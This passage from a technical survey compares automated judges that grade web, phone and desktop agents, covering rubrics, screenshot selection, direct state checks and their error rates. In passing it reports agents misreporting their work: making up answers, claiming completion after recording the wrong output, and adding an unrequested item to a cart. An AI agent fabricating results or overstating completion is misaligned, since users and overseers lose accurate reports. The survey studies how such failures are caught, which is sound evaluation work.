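Adding the screen comparison raises recall for every agent but lowers precision for three of the four. The comparison seems to help the judge recognize successful runs more than catch failures. It would probably help less on many web tasks, because the first screen is often a home page and the last a page of results, and the difference between them doesn't show whether the agent chose the right item.

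The o3 runs also show that a high agreement rate can be misleading. CUAJudge agreed with the rules on 89.4% of them, its highest rate for any agent, but more than half of the o3 runs it accepted had failed according to the rules.

CUAJudge agreed with human evaluators on 93.7% of 288 runs sampled during training, with a precision of 94.5% and a recall of 93.8%. That agreement rate is higher than WebJudge's 85.7%, but it doesn't show that CUAJudge is better on websites. GPT-5 wrote the training tasks and was instructed to give each one a single explicit target and exact criteria for completion. A typical task was to apply a light gray fill to cells A1 to F1 in a spreadsheet. The requirements for such a task are much easier to list and check than those for finding the cheapest car on a live website.

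Screenshot selection in CUAJudge can also be done cheaply. When Xue, Liao and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B instead of GPT-5-mini at this stage, the cost of judging 107 runs fell from $2.00 to $0.40, and precision rose from 65.6% to 70.3%.

### Human and automatic scores on the leaderboard

Ohio State University's NLP group runs the official Online-Mind2Web leaderboard, which ranks human and automatic evaluation results separately. The group asks developers to run WebJudge with o4-mini and to remove the final answer and any other agent output from the action log.

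Human evaluation is the main measure. Careerflow, the company that provides the official human reviews, says on its page *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* that developers must submit both a WebJudge score and a human score. Reviewing all 300 runs costs $3,500, or nearly $12 per run.

Scores have risen quickly since 2025, when Operator led with 61.3%. Careerflow now lists human-judged scores of 97.67% for Hark's Handoff and 97.3% for Yutori's Navigator n1.5. An earlier version of Navigator, from November 2025, scored 78.7%.

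For that earlier version, WebJudge gave a much lower score than the human reviewers. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) reports both kinds of evaluation, with human reviews by the company Halluminate. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, lists these pairs of scores:

| Agent | Human reviewers | WebJudge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator (November 2025) | 78.7% | 64.7% | −14.0 |
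| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | −11.7 |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% | −13.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | +4.3 |

Careerflow gives the same human scores for Navigator and Gemini. The WebJudge scores come from Steel.dev's list.

For three of the four agents, the difference is far larger than the 3.8 points that Xue and colleagues found on average. If both evaluations covered the same 300 runs, the reviewers accepted 236 of Navigator's runs and WebJudge accepted 194. WebJudge must then have rejected at least 42 of the 236 runs that the reviewers accepted, or about 18%. The number is higher if WebJudge also accepted some runs that the reviewers rejected. The reviewers may have been wrong to accept some of the runs that WebJudge rejected, since people also miss failures like the one in the Porsche run.

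The ranking also changes. The reviewers put Claude 4.5 last, while WebJudge puts it second. In their own test, Xue and colleagues had found that WebJudge ranked agents much as people did, and they recommended it for comparing agents during development. These later scores suggest that it can misrank agents even when their human scores differ by 14 points.

A strict judge becomes a bigger problem as agents improve, because they produce more successful runs for it to reject. If WebJudge rejected 18% of the successful runs of an agent with a true success rate of 97%, that agent would score about 80%. Two agents near the top could then get different scores mainly because one of them set filters the way the judge's prompt requires.

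Some developers use other judges. Steel.dev lists scores of 97.0% for Browser Use's cloud agent, which Browser Use measured with its own judge, and 93.0% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI measured with a different judge that reads screenshots. Steel.dev warns that such scores aren't directly comparable, even though the benchmark is the same.

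## The case for scoring each requirement against its own evidence

WebJudge's final call can skip a key point. CUAJudge requires a label for each key point but still judges them all together from the same screenshots. Some researchers, many of them at Microsoft, think a judge should score each requirement separately, against its own evidence.

Rosset and colleagues had a similar problem with their own judge, whose prompts had grown to about 1,800 lines. The model sometimes failed to apply rules that were in the prompts. It helped somewhat to make the model state which rules it had checked before it gave a verdict. A list of requirements may have the same problem, since a model can read an item without checking it if it doesn't have to record a result.

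### Fara-7B's three judges

Microsoft trained Fara-7B in 2025 on successful runs by other agents. It used three judges, which it calls verifiers, to decide which runs to keep.

The alignment verifier uses only text to judge overall whether the agent's actions and answer fit the task. The rubric verifier divides the task into criteria, assigns points to each, scores the agent on them, and passes the run if the agent earns more than 80% of the points. The multimodal verifier picks the most informative screenshots, then checks whether they agree with the agent's answer and appear to show a completed task. It should catch, for example, a calorie count for a smoothie that no screenshot supports.

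Microsoft found that no single verifier was enough. Rubric scores were more useful for tasks that involve finding information, while purchases and bookings often needed a check of the screenshots. Microsoft estimated from 600 runs that judging with o4-mini cost about 2 cents per run, compared with 57 cents for attempting the task.

Partial credit can let a run pass even when it misses a requirement, though. Suppose a rubric for the Porsche task gives two points to each of the five requirements. The failed run scores 8 out of 10, which is at the threshold. If the lowest price is worth only one point, the run scores 9 out of 10 and passes, even though the agent chose the wrong car. Another verifier would then have to catch the mistake.

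Fara-7B's multimodal verifier picks screenshots for the task as a whole, so no criterion in the rubric gets its own screenshots. The judges therefore score the requirements separately without looking for separate evidence for each one.

### Fact groups in WebGym

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of nearly 300,000 tasks for training web agents. Its rubrics use facts instead of points. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each task, with one or more groups of facts. Each group covers one part of the task, and each fact is a single thing to verify. About 80% of the tasks have three facts or fewer.

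In one of the harder tasks, the agent has to find an upcoming piano concert in the US or Canada by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition. It also has to report details about the pianist and the concert. The rubric has three groups and nine facts:

| Group | Facts |
|---|---|
| Eligible concert | The date is in the future; the location is in the US or Canada |
| Pianist | Name; competition year and prize; link to a video of the final performance |
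| Concert details | Date; city; venue; link to the event page |

The number of facts is also the task's difficulty rating. Bai and colleagues use the groups to create easier tasks, each keeping at least one group with three or more facts. They derive five easier versions from the piano task, with three to seven facts each. The easiest version covers only the pianist.

GPT-4o is prompted to write rubrics whose facts are as detailed as possible, with some exceptions. A request for "contact details" stays a single fact, because the user didn't ask separately for a phone number, an email address and a street address. Alternatives joined by "or" also count as one fact, as does a calculation with several steps.

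GPT-4o first classifies each screenshot as relevant to the task or not, and keeps it if in doubt. It then checks each fact separately against the screenshots it kept. It also checks every claim in the agent's final answer against the same screenshots, and the prompt includes a warning that agents often make up answers. The run succeeds only if it passes every check, with no partial credit.

Bai and colleagues give an example of how a rubric can change a verdict. A user asked which food groups the Whole30 diet eliminates and why. The agent listed the food groups correctly but gave only general reasons, such as identifying food sensitivities. When the judge had only the task description, it passed the run. With the rubric, it passed the list of food groups but rejected the reasons, because the agent hadn't explained why the diet excludes each group. The human label for the run was also "failure".

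A judge that checks facts separately may miss how they fit together. In the piano task, an agent might report the prize of one pianist and the concert of another. Each fact and each claim in the answer would still appear in some screenshot. The judge sees the whole task each time, so it might notice the mismatch, but none of the checks is specifically for this.

The published prompts may also miss incomplete answers. The fact check covers only what the screenshots show, and the answer check covers only what the agent claimed, so an agent that saw the venue but never told the user could pass both. In the Whole30 example, however, the judge did check whether the answer covered each group, which would catch such an omission.

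### How the Universal Verifier gathers evidence

Rosset and colleagues published the Universal Verifier in April 2026, and Microsoft made it the official judge for WebTailBench. It is also available commercially, and developers can use it to grade agents or produce rewards for training, according to Browserbase's *building verifiers for computer use agents*.

The Universal Verifier gives each criterion its own screenshots. Rosset and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping run. The user asked the agent to find the men's face wash that *GQ* or *Men's Health* rated highest and order it from Amazon.

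The judge starts by writing a rubric from the task alone. An early version wrote the rubric and scored the run in the same call, and the model tended to write lenient criteria that the run would meet. Now the model is given the run only after the rubric is finished. A second call checks whether any criteria depend on each other, so that the agent doesn't lose points several times for one mistake.

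The rubric for the face wash task has three criteria: identify the product, find it on Amazon and start the purchase. The model first scores them from the action log, without any screenshots. It then looks at every screenshot and rates its relevance to each criterion from 0 to 10. If a run has T + 1 screenshots and the rubric has N criteria, the ratings form a matrix with T + 1 rows and N columns. These are four of the 14 rows for the face wash run:

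| Screenshot | Identify the product | Find it on Amazon | Start the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

For each criterion, the judge keeps the k screenshots with the highest ratings. It breaks ties in favor of the later screenshot, which is more likely to show the current state of the page. If a criterion has a screenshot rated above 7, the judge can also drop earlier ones rated below 5. The judge therefore keeps screenshot 9 as evidence for the first criterion even though it is useless for the other two. WebJudge could drop such a screenshot because it scores each one only once.

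A fixed k can still be too small. If the agent has to find the lowest price across eight shops and k is 5, no selection can include a page from each shop. The judge may then have to rely on the agent's own record of the missing prices.

### From evidence to scores

The model next writes down what each selected screenshot shows about the criteria it was selected for. Some criteria are conditional, and the judge uses this evidence to decide which of them apply. For example, a user might want organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. The rubric contains a criterion for each case, but only one should count.

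Another call compares the rubric's assumptions with what the agent found on the website. The rubric might assume that a product is still on sale when the manufacturer has discontinued it. The model then scores the whole rubric again, this time with the screenshots. If the screenshots contradict the agent's claims, the judge relies on the screenshots.

Rosset and colleagues score the rubric twice, once with screenshots and once from the action log alone, because screenshots can make it harder to notice that an agent has invented something. A judge model that sees the right information on a page may fill in the gaps in the agent's account. The log-only score shows whether the agent's own actions support its claims, and a difference between the two scores is a reason to look more closely.

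The errors can be small. In the face wash run, the agent copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron" and lost a point. In another run, the agent had to look up the performance of an image-captioning model. It reported a 6.2% improvement on one measure, but the paper it had opened gave 2.8%.

WebGym judges each fact in a separate call, using the same screenshots every time. The Universal Verifier finds separate screenshots for each criterion, then scores all the criteria in one call. Scoring them together makes it easier to notice when two requirements don't fit together, for example when a prize and a concert belong to different pianists. But the model could still give too little attention to one criterion in a long rubric.

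After scoring the rubric, the judge looks for side effects. This partly answers the objection that a list can't include every harmful thing an agent might do. In one run, a user asked the agent to compare two shops' shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart. The rubric didn't cover this because the task was only to answer a question. The judge adds side effects to the rubric as new criteria, with more points for more serious ones. If an agent has 10 out of 10 points and earns none of the two points for an added criterion, its score falls to 10 out of 12, or 83%.

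### The process score and the outcome

The Universal Verifier gives two results. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task, and the outcome is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. The process score is

r_proc = Σ earned points_i / Σ maximum points_i

Both sums run over the set A of criteria that apply. Criteria whose conditions weren't met are left out of both.

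In one example, a user wanted to know the cost of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi and back, or to be told if there were no flights on the requested dates. The agent earned 2 out of 2 points for searching correctly, 7 out of 7 for checking whether direct flights existed, and 1 out of 4 for reporting the cost of the seat. Its process score was 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the last criterion wouldn't have applied, and the same points on the other two would have made the score 9/9, or 1.

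The process score and the outcome can differ when something outside the agent's control prevents success. Suppose an agent finds the right product but can't add it to the cart without logging in, and the user hasn't provided a password. If the agent reports the problem, it gets full process credit, but the outcome is a failure because the user didn't get the product. A judge that gave only a single verdict would have to either penalize the agent for the login page or count the task as done.

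Rosset and colleagues treat login pages, CAPTCHAs, sold-out products and closed businesses as outside the agent's control. They still deduct points for avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product, ignoring a useful filter or giving up after one attempt. These are some of their rules:

| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A login page blocks the agent, which reports it | Success | Failure |
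| The agent gets around the problem and delivers the right result | Success | Success |
| The agent chooses the wrong product or date | Loses points | Failure if it affects the goal |
| The agent adds an unwanted item to the cart | Loses points | Failure |
| The agent stops before a purchase that needs the user's permission | Success | Success |
| The agent stops there although it has permission | Failure | Failure |

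The rule about permission can reverse a verdict. The instruction in the face wash task is to buy the product, but the rubric requires the agent to start the purchase and stop before completing it. Lù and colleagues counted the cereal run from AgentRewardBench as a failure, but it might be a success under that rule, since the agent stopped with the right cereal in the cart. A judge and a human reviewer can therefore disagree about a run even when both know what the agent did.

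The model decides the outcome in a separate call, based on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, rather than deriving it automatically from the rubric. The judge treats a price rounded from $5.95 to $6 as acceptable to most users, and a booking through OpenTable as usually acceptable to someone who asked for Resy. It can pass a run that fails a stated requirement if it judges the requirement unimportant. It can also fail a run with a high process score, as it should in the Porsche run, where most of the work was correct.

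In a sense, this brings back the single overall verdict, but only after the earlier steps have gathered and checked the evidence. Rosset and colleagues also let an AI agent revise the judge's code and prompts. In the agent's version, the model receives the process score before deciding the outcome. If the score is at least 95%, the model can fail the run only by naming a specific critical problem. This was the agent's most effective change, although repeated tests showed that some of the apparent improvement was luck.

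### Checking what the agent claims

Unlike WebJudge, the Universal Verifier reads the agent's final answer, but it checks the claims against the screenshots, using five categories:

| Category | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Failure | A screenshot shows a booking calendar, but the agent says there is no booking system |
| Fabrication | Failure | The agent gives a price that appears in no screenshot |
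| Omission | Failure | The agent names the top hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions |
| Supported inference from absence | Success | No page shows a way to book, so the agent says online booking isn't available |
| Visual confirmation without an explicit statement | Success | The user wants female cardiologists, and the agent doesn't mention gender, but the photos appear to show women |

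The rule on fabrication reverses the WebVoyager judge's instruction to accept information that no screenshot shows. But the Universal Verifier still accepts some claims without direct proof. For example, an agent can't take a screenshot of a booking system that doesn't exist, so the judge accepts the system's absence from all the pages as evidence that there isn't one.

The line between an omission and a supported inference is less clear. It depends partly on whether the missing thing is "commonly known to exist". The model's background knowledge includes the hockey conference's second division, so the model can detect that the agent didn't look far enough. That knowledge probably doesn't cover whether a small restaurant takes online bookings. If the restaurant does take them, but the agent never opened the right page, the judge could wrongly accept the claim that it doesn't.

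### The Porsche run again

The Universal Verifier found the cheaper car in the search results, so it rejected the Porsche run. Choosing screenshots for each criterion probably helped. The list of results is strong evidence of which car is cheapest, so the judge had good reason to keep it and compare its prices with the chosen car's.

The reviewer who was at first inclined to accept the Porsche run described two similar cases. In one, the user wanted a weekly house-cleaning service. The agent selected a weekly filter on one platform but recommended a cleaner it had found elsewhere, and nothing showed that this cleaner came every week. In the other, the agent listed plausible-sounding services for several UPS locations, but no screenshot showed them.

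The cleaning run shows why finding some evidence for each requirement isn't enough. The screenshots showed a weekly filter, but it applied to a different group of cleaners. A judge that only looked for the word "weekly" would have accepted it. The reviewer chose these cases as examples of mistakes that the judge had helped to find, so they show the method at its best.

### What the extra checks cost

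Rosset and colleagues counted the model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria. The judge kept up to five screenshots per criterion, so it could have kept 15 different screenshots, but it kept only 10.

| Step | Calls |
|---|---|
| Write the rubric, check for dependencies and score from the action log | 3 |
| Rate the relevance of the screenshots | 47 |
| Extract evidence from the selected screenshots | 10 |
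| Decide which conditional criteria apply | 1 |
| Check the rubric's assumptions | 1 |
| Score the rubric with the screenshots | 1 |
| Look for side effects | 1 |
| Decide the outcome | 1 |
| Total | 65 |

WebJudge would need 47 + 2 = 49 calls for the same run, so the Universal Verifier makes 16 more, or about a third more.

The difference in calls between the Universal Verifier and WebJudge matters less for longer runs, because both judges make one call for each screenshot. With 100 screenshots, if the number selected stayed the same, WebJudge would need 102 calls and the Universal Verifier 118. Adding criteria can have a larger effect. With nine criteria and 47 screenshots, the Universal Verifier might have to extract evidence from as many as 45 screenshots, for a total of 100 calls. WebJudge would still need 49, however many key points it listed.

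Some calls cost much less than others, so the number of calls doesn't directly measure cost. A smaller model such as o4-mini can rate the screenshots for the Universal Verifier, which leaves 18 calls for the larger model. WebJudge needs only two calls to the larger model when the small model that Xue and colleagues trained selects the screenshots. If both judges use a small model for the screenshots, the Universal Verifier makes nine times as many calls to the larger model.

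The judge can also repeat its last three steps several times and take the median process score and the majority outcome verdict, which reduces random variation. Five rounds instead of one would add 12 calls, for a total of 77. The extra time may be less of a problem than the extra cost, since the judge can rate all the screenshots in parallel and then extract evidence from the selected ones the same way.

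Developers can save some work by writing the rubric in advance. Microsoft publishes a rubric with each of WebTailBench's 609 tasks, and revised the rubrics in May 2026 when it updated the tasks. The benchmark therefore scores every agent on the same criteria, but any mistake in a rubric affects every agent's score.

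## The case for checking page and application state directly

The Universal Verifier looks for separate evidence for each requirement, but only in the recording. If no screenshot shows whether the agent saved a file or completed an order, a better checklist or choice of screenshots won't help. Some researchers therefore want the judge to inspect the website, phone or computer that the agent used.

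*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between surface state, which screenshots show, and latent state, such as files, settings and background processes, which screenshots may not show. Checking the state can also be much easier than doing the task. To buy a book, an agent has to search a shop, place an order and pay. A judge with access to the account only has to open the order page and see whether the book is there.

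### How VeriCUA checks a run

VeriCUA, the judge that Sun and colleagues built, runs after the agent stops. It inspects the final state of the machine if it has access, and can use a recording if it doesn't.

The judge first explores the environment. On a phone, it lists the installed apps, the relevant folders and the structure of the databases. A user who asks an agent to save a note doesn't say where the app keeps its notes, so the judge has to find out before it can check whether the note was saved.

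VeriCUA then writes a rubric, having already seen something of the result. Each requirement is either hard or soft. The run has to meet every hard requirement, while soft ones are extra checks that can't make up for missing a hard one. The prompt calls for requirements about the final state, not the agent's method, which is the opposite of WebJudge's rule about using the sort function. It also includes instructions to treat counts as exact and not to require a particular folder unless the user named one.

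Next, the model chooses how to check each requirement. It can inspect the screen or write a small check in code, such as testing whether a folder contains a certain file. It tries to check each hard requirement twice, using different sources where possible. The code can use only a fixed set of read-only commands, so that the judge doesn't change what it is checking.

Fixed rules then turn the findings into a status for each requirement:

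| Status | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| MET | One confirmation from a lasting source, such as a file, a database or a stored setting |
| UNMET | Two separate checks that both contradict the requirement |
| UNKNOWN | Anything less |

VeriCUA can use the agent's statement that it has finished to decide where to look, but it can't mark a requirement MET based on that statement or on a screenshot taken before the action in question. The run succeeds if every hard requirement is MET and fails if any is UNMET. If some are UNKNOWN and none is UNMET, VeriCUA abstains.

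In one AndroidWorld run, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported that it had finished. Two other judges accepted the run, but VeriCUA rejected it after reading the phone's media store.

### Results on phones and desktops

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on OSWorld, AndroidWorld (phone apps), and ScienceBoard (scientific software). They compared it with a judge that reads only the instruction and the final screenshot, and with a method in which a model writes a script for each task that inspects the machine. All three methods used Gemini 3 Flash, and the benchmarks' official rules determined the correct verdicts.

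| Benchmark | Judge | False positive rate | Precision | Recall | Runs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Final screenshot | 15.4% | 79.3% | 69.7% | 100% |
| | Generated script | 16.9% | 77.8% | 84.8% | 100% |
| | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 90.6% | 87.9% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Final screenshot | 27.9% | 68.2% | 75.0% | 100% |
| | Generated script | 25.9% | 70.6% | 78.1% | 100% |
| | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 78% |
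| ScienceBoard | Final screenshot | 24.8% | 42.9% | 60.0% | 100% |
| | Generated script | 21.7% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 100% |
| | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 77.4% | 60.0% | 70% |

Compared with the screenshot judge, VeriCUA has half the false positive rate on AndroidWorld and OSWorld, and about a fifth of the rate on ScienceBoard. But access to the machine doesn't prevent false successes by itself, because the generated script could also inspect the machine and accepted almost as many failed runs as the screenshot judge. Sun and colleagues found that scripts written without first inspecting the application could check the wrong place.

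In a further test on AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reported three false successes whether it could inspect only the screen or also use code. With only the screen, it reached a verdict on 45% of the runs instead of 82%, and its recall was 57.6% instead of 87.9%. So the strict evidence rules probably kept false successes low, while access to files and databases helped the judge confirm runs that had succeeded.

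The table counts every abstention as a rejection. This makes the false positive rate look better, since a judge that abstained on every run would have a false positive rate of zero, but it also lowers recall. On OSWorld, VeriCUA failed to accept about 46 of the 160 successful runs. The published rates imply that it abstained on about 42 of these and wrongly rejected only four. A developer who treats "unresolved" as "failed" would give those 42 runs no credit. Developers could instead leave them out of the training data or send them to a human reviewer.

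Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false successes on OSWorld to official rules that wrongly failed the run. If they are right, VeriCUA accepted only 10 of about 183 runs that really failed, or 5%. The same correction might lower the other judges' rates too, but the paper doesn't give corrected figures for them.

The comparison also leaves out stronger screenshot judges such as WebJudge and the Universal Verifier, which search the whole run. The screenshot judge in the table sees only a single image, so these results don't show how much VeriCUA would improve on a judge that uses a recording well.

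### One checklist, scored twice

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Each task comes with a checklist, about seven items long on average, and code that checks the items against files or the application's own data. The paper compares how human annotators, a model judge and the code scored the same items for 120 completed runs.

The model judge works somewhat like the Universal Verifier. For each item, it picks the steps most likely to contain evidence and reads their screenshots. It can request more screenshots if those aren't enough.

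| | Model judge | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotators on each item | 92.2% | 97.3% |
| Correct task verdicts | 95 of 120 (79%) | 113 of 120 (94%) |

A difference of 5 points per item becomes 15 points per task, because a run succeeds only if it meets every requirement, and one wrong item can reverse the verdict. If the model judge's errors were spread independently over seven items, it would get the whole list right for only about 57% of tasks. It did better than that, probably because its errors were concentrated in certain runs and because some didn't affect the verdict, as when a run fails two items and the judge catches only one.

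In one near miss, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The sheet looks almost right in a screenshot, but code that reads each cell separately easily detects the mistake. Rewording the requirement would not make the cell boundary clearer in the image.

The comparison favors code in one respect, because Wei and colleagues kept only tasks that code could check and set aside 17 that needed a visual judgment. A diagram's file, for example, may list the boxes and arrows without making it clear whether an arrow appears to connect the right two boxes. A screenshot is better evidence for that. Wei and colleagues also don't report how many of each method's wrong verdicts were false successes, so the result shows that code was more accurate but not that it was less lenient.

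### Code that looks in the wrong place

Code checks can also give wrong results. In another OpenComputer task, the agent had to import three photos into the program darktable, tag them and give them star ratings. It did everything correctly, but the code marked four of the ten items as failed. All four concerned the tag, which the code looked for in a database file where darktable no longer stored tag definitions. A model judge that read the screenshots passed all ten items, and its disagreement with the code exposed the bug.

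Wei and colleagues checked 450 simple trial runs for such errors and found that the code was at fault in 76, about one in six. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of them. Before the repairs, the code agreed with the annotators on 85.2% of the 120 test runs, only about 6 points more than the model judge. Afterwards it agreed on 94.1%.

Much of code's advantage in this test therefore came from debugging. Debugging is worthwhile for a desktop application because the same code works for many tasks and the developer controls which version of the application runs, unlike on a live website.

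Even when the code would work, the judge has to choose a useful check. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a different judge, also named VeriCUA, in which one model chooses what to check and another operates the application to check it. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 chose a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. A much smaller model, trained on the results of earlier checks, chose to look for a slide without notes, and one such slide was enough to prove that the run had failed.

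### How much access adds

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models with and without tools for inspecting the environment. With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains varied widely by task. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than 2 on tasks with a Postgres database. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini scored with them, so a stronger model can make up for some of the missing access.

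Cui and colleagues ran a similar test with VAGEN, a judge that reads the recording first and inspects the machine only if the recording isn't enough. On OSWorld runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN agreed with the official rules 83.1% of the time with its inspection tools and 78.5% without them. Most of the difference came from the ability to click through the application. Agreement fell to 79.4% without that ability, but only to 82.0% without the code tools. This is encouraging for web tasks, where a judge may be able to open a page even though it can't query the database behind it.

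Neither test shows whether extra access mainly prevents false successes or false failures. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, counted the two kinds of error separately for each criterion. Over-acceptance means that the judge marks a criterion as met when humans say it is unmet, and over-rejection is the reverse. One of their two datasets covers personal tasks such as managing a calendar and sending messages. Of its 396 criteria, humans marked 236 as unmet and 160 as met. With Gemini 3 Flash, four judges had these error rates:

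| Judge | What it reads | Over-acceptance | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The agent's environment, using its tools | 6% | 4% |
| AutoRubric | The trajectory, including what each tool returned | 10% | 4% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, using its own tools | 21% | 19% |
| Archipelago | Changed files and text extracted from them | 3% | 50% |

Archipelago accepts the fewest unmet criteria, but it also rejects half of the criteria the agent met. Many of the criteria concern actions such as sending a message, which may leave little trace in the files Archipelago reads. Missing evidence can therefore make a judge too strict as well as too lenient, depending on what it does when it finds no proof.

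AutoRubric can't inspect the environment, yet it does nearly as well as Gandalf, and the difference isn't statistically clear. A good record may be enough to judge a run when every tool reports what it did. Most browser agents don't produce such a record, because a click returns only another page.

The second dataset has 2,464 criteria from investment-banking tasks. When Dücker and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol in Gandalf, over-acceptances on this dataset fell from about 115 to 22, but over-rejections rose from 111 to 266, and overall F1 showed no clear change. In a separate test, removing Gandalf's market-data and filing tools made no clear difference either. The agent had often already saved the relevant data in files that Gandalf could open.

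These error rates are for single criteria, and the banking rubrics have about 100 criteria per task. The error rates therefore can't be compared directly with the false positive rates for whole runs.

### What a judge can read on a live web page

Most of this evidence comes from phones, desktops and simulated workplaces, where researchers control the machine. On AndroidWorld, for example, VeriCUA has administrator access and can read every data store that the official rules check. But an outside judge normally can't query a website's database, because it belongs to the company that runs the site.

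Researchers can avoid the problem by building their own websites. *LoWAgent* (2026) checks database records and the final page, and looks for unintended changes when a task implies that nothing else should change. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) generates sites that keep their data in the browser's storage, where a script can read it. *WebPageBench* (2026) uses a log of events from its mock sites and needs no model judge. But its checks ignore the order of events, and an agent could trigger the right events without understanding the task. The mock sites also leave out real payments, changing content and defenses against bots.

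On a live site, the judge has to rely on what reaches the browser:

| Source | What it can show | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Page address | The type of page, the search terms and sometimes the filters | Many sites don't put filters in the address |
| Accessibility tree | Text and prices, the contents of form fields, ticked boxes and link addresses | It covers only what the page has loaded |
| Document Object Model | Selected options and attributes that a screenshot doesn't show | A redesign can break code that reads it |
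| Browser storage | On some sites, the basket or saved settings | The format differs between sites, and much of the data may be on the server |

*StressWeb* (2026) records the Document Object Model after every action, and scripts written for each task check it at several points. They can confirm, for instance, that the agent filled in the required fields before submitting a form.

Sun and colleagues give an example from WebArena in which the page's structure contained information missing from the last screenshot. The agent had to find shoes in a certain category below a price limit, and the final screen showed cheap shoes. However, the accessibility tree showed that the page was a keyword search instead of the category page, and it listed prices above the limit.

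The tree could help in the Porsche run too. It would probably contain each car's price as text, so the judge could search for the lowest one instead of reading small print in an image. It wouldn't include cars that the page hadn't loaded, and VeriCUA's search tool returns at most 40 matching lines, so the judge could still miss a cheaper car in a long list. A ticked box in the tree would show that the agent had selected "certified", but the judge would still have to look at the results to see whether the site had applied the filter.

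Giving a judge the page structure doesn't always make its verdicts more accurate. On recorded WebArena runs, VeriCUA could settle 33% of cases from screenshots alone and 75% when it also had accessibility trees. Its accuracy was 80.0% in both setups because it uses a model's initial judgment when it can't settle a case, and those judgments were apparently right about as often as the checks. With trees alone, it settled 85% of cases, but its accuracy fell to 76.7%.

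Letting the judge operate the website hasn't helped much so far. Wang and colleagues tested their judge on 100 runs from a corrected version of WebArena. It agreed with the official rules on 62.75% of verdicts, compared with 57.75% for the best judge that used only the recording. On OSWorld, the same judge reached 82.0%. They trained it only on desktop tasks, which may explain part of the gap between the two benchmarks.

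A judge that returns to a live site may also find that the evidence is behind a login or appears only after several clicks. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark that checks agents' answers against the web pages they cite, tells its task writers to avoid both, as well as search pages whose addresses keep changing. Shi and colleagues left shopping and travel out of their web-search tasks because prices and addresses change quickly. The judge could also change the account it was checking, for example by adding a car to the user's saved list.

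A developer can avoid most of these problems by saving the URL and accessibility tree with every screenshot, as Lù and colleagues did for AgentRewardBench. The judge can then search the page as it was when the agent saw it, although it still can't check whether the company's server recorded the order.

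## Does listing requirements cut false successes?

Listing requirements probably cuts false successes, but it usually adds false failures too. In the closest thing to a controlled test, all three judges became more precise when they had a rubric, but two also missed more of the successful runs. Some papers report much larger reductions, but in their comparisons the model, screenshots or prompts changed along with the list. In the best-known of these comparisons, a stronger model explains most of the drop.

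### The same judge with and without a rubric

Bai and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 27B as judges, both with WebGym's rubrics and with only the task description. They compared the verdicts with human labels on 80 runs, with ten at each difficulty level from one to six facts and about five at each level from seven to ten.

With the rubric, accuracy and precision rose for all three models. GPT-4o had the largest gain in precision but also the largest drop in recall. Recall fell slightly for Qwen3-VL and didn't fall for Gemma 3. Bai and colleagues blame the lost recall on overly strict rubrics, which they think are almost impossible to avoid when a language model writes them.

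GPT-4o missed more successes but its accuracy still rose, so the rubric must have removed more false successes than it added false failures. But with only 80 runs, a few verdicts could account for the difference. If half the runs succeeded, each additional success the judge rejects lowers its recall by 2.5 points.

The sample may also understate both effects. Bai and colleagues chose the runs so that WebGym's own judge had accepted nearly half of them at each level of difficulty. If that judge normally accepts a smaller share, the sample contains too few of the runs it rejects, which are the ones where the rubric either catches a failure or wrongly rejects a success.

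A rubric also gives the judge more to check. The judge has to check every part of the rubric, and a single rejection fails the run. Without a rubric, it checks once whether the screenshots support the agent's answer and whether the answer fits the task. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the facts an agent got right, and that these errors are independent. It would then reject 14% of the successful runs on tasks with three facts and 37% on tasks with nine, even if every rubric were perfect.

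Some of the gain in precision could come from this repeated questioning, whatever the questions are. Researchers could test this by asking the overall question several times and accepting a run only if every answer was yes. Bai and colleagues don't report such a test. Their prompt for choosing screenshots also contains the rubric, so removing the rubric may change which screenshots the judge keeps.

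In the Whole30 example, the judge decided without the rubric that the screenshots supported the agent's general reasons for eliminating the food groups, but decided with the rubric that they didn't. Checking the reasons as a separate item may have corrected a careless reading, though the human label doesn't show which reading was right.

### A benchmark with hard cases

The next comparison relies partly on the 1,019 runs in *OSReward* (July 2026). They cover websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows, and come from agents built on four model families. Three annotators labeled each run independently. All three agreed on 75% of the runs they examined, and two senior reviewers resolved or discarded the rest. In the final set, 440 runs succeeded and 579 failed.

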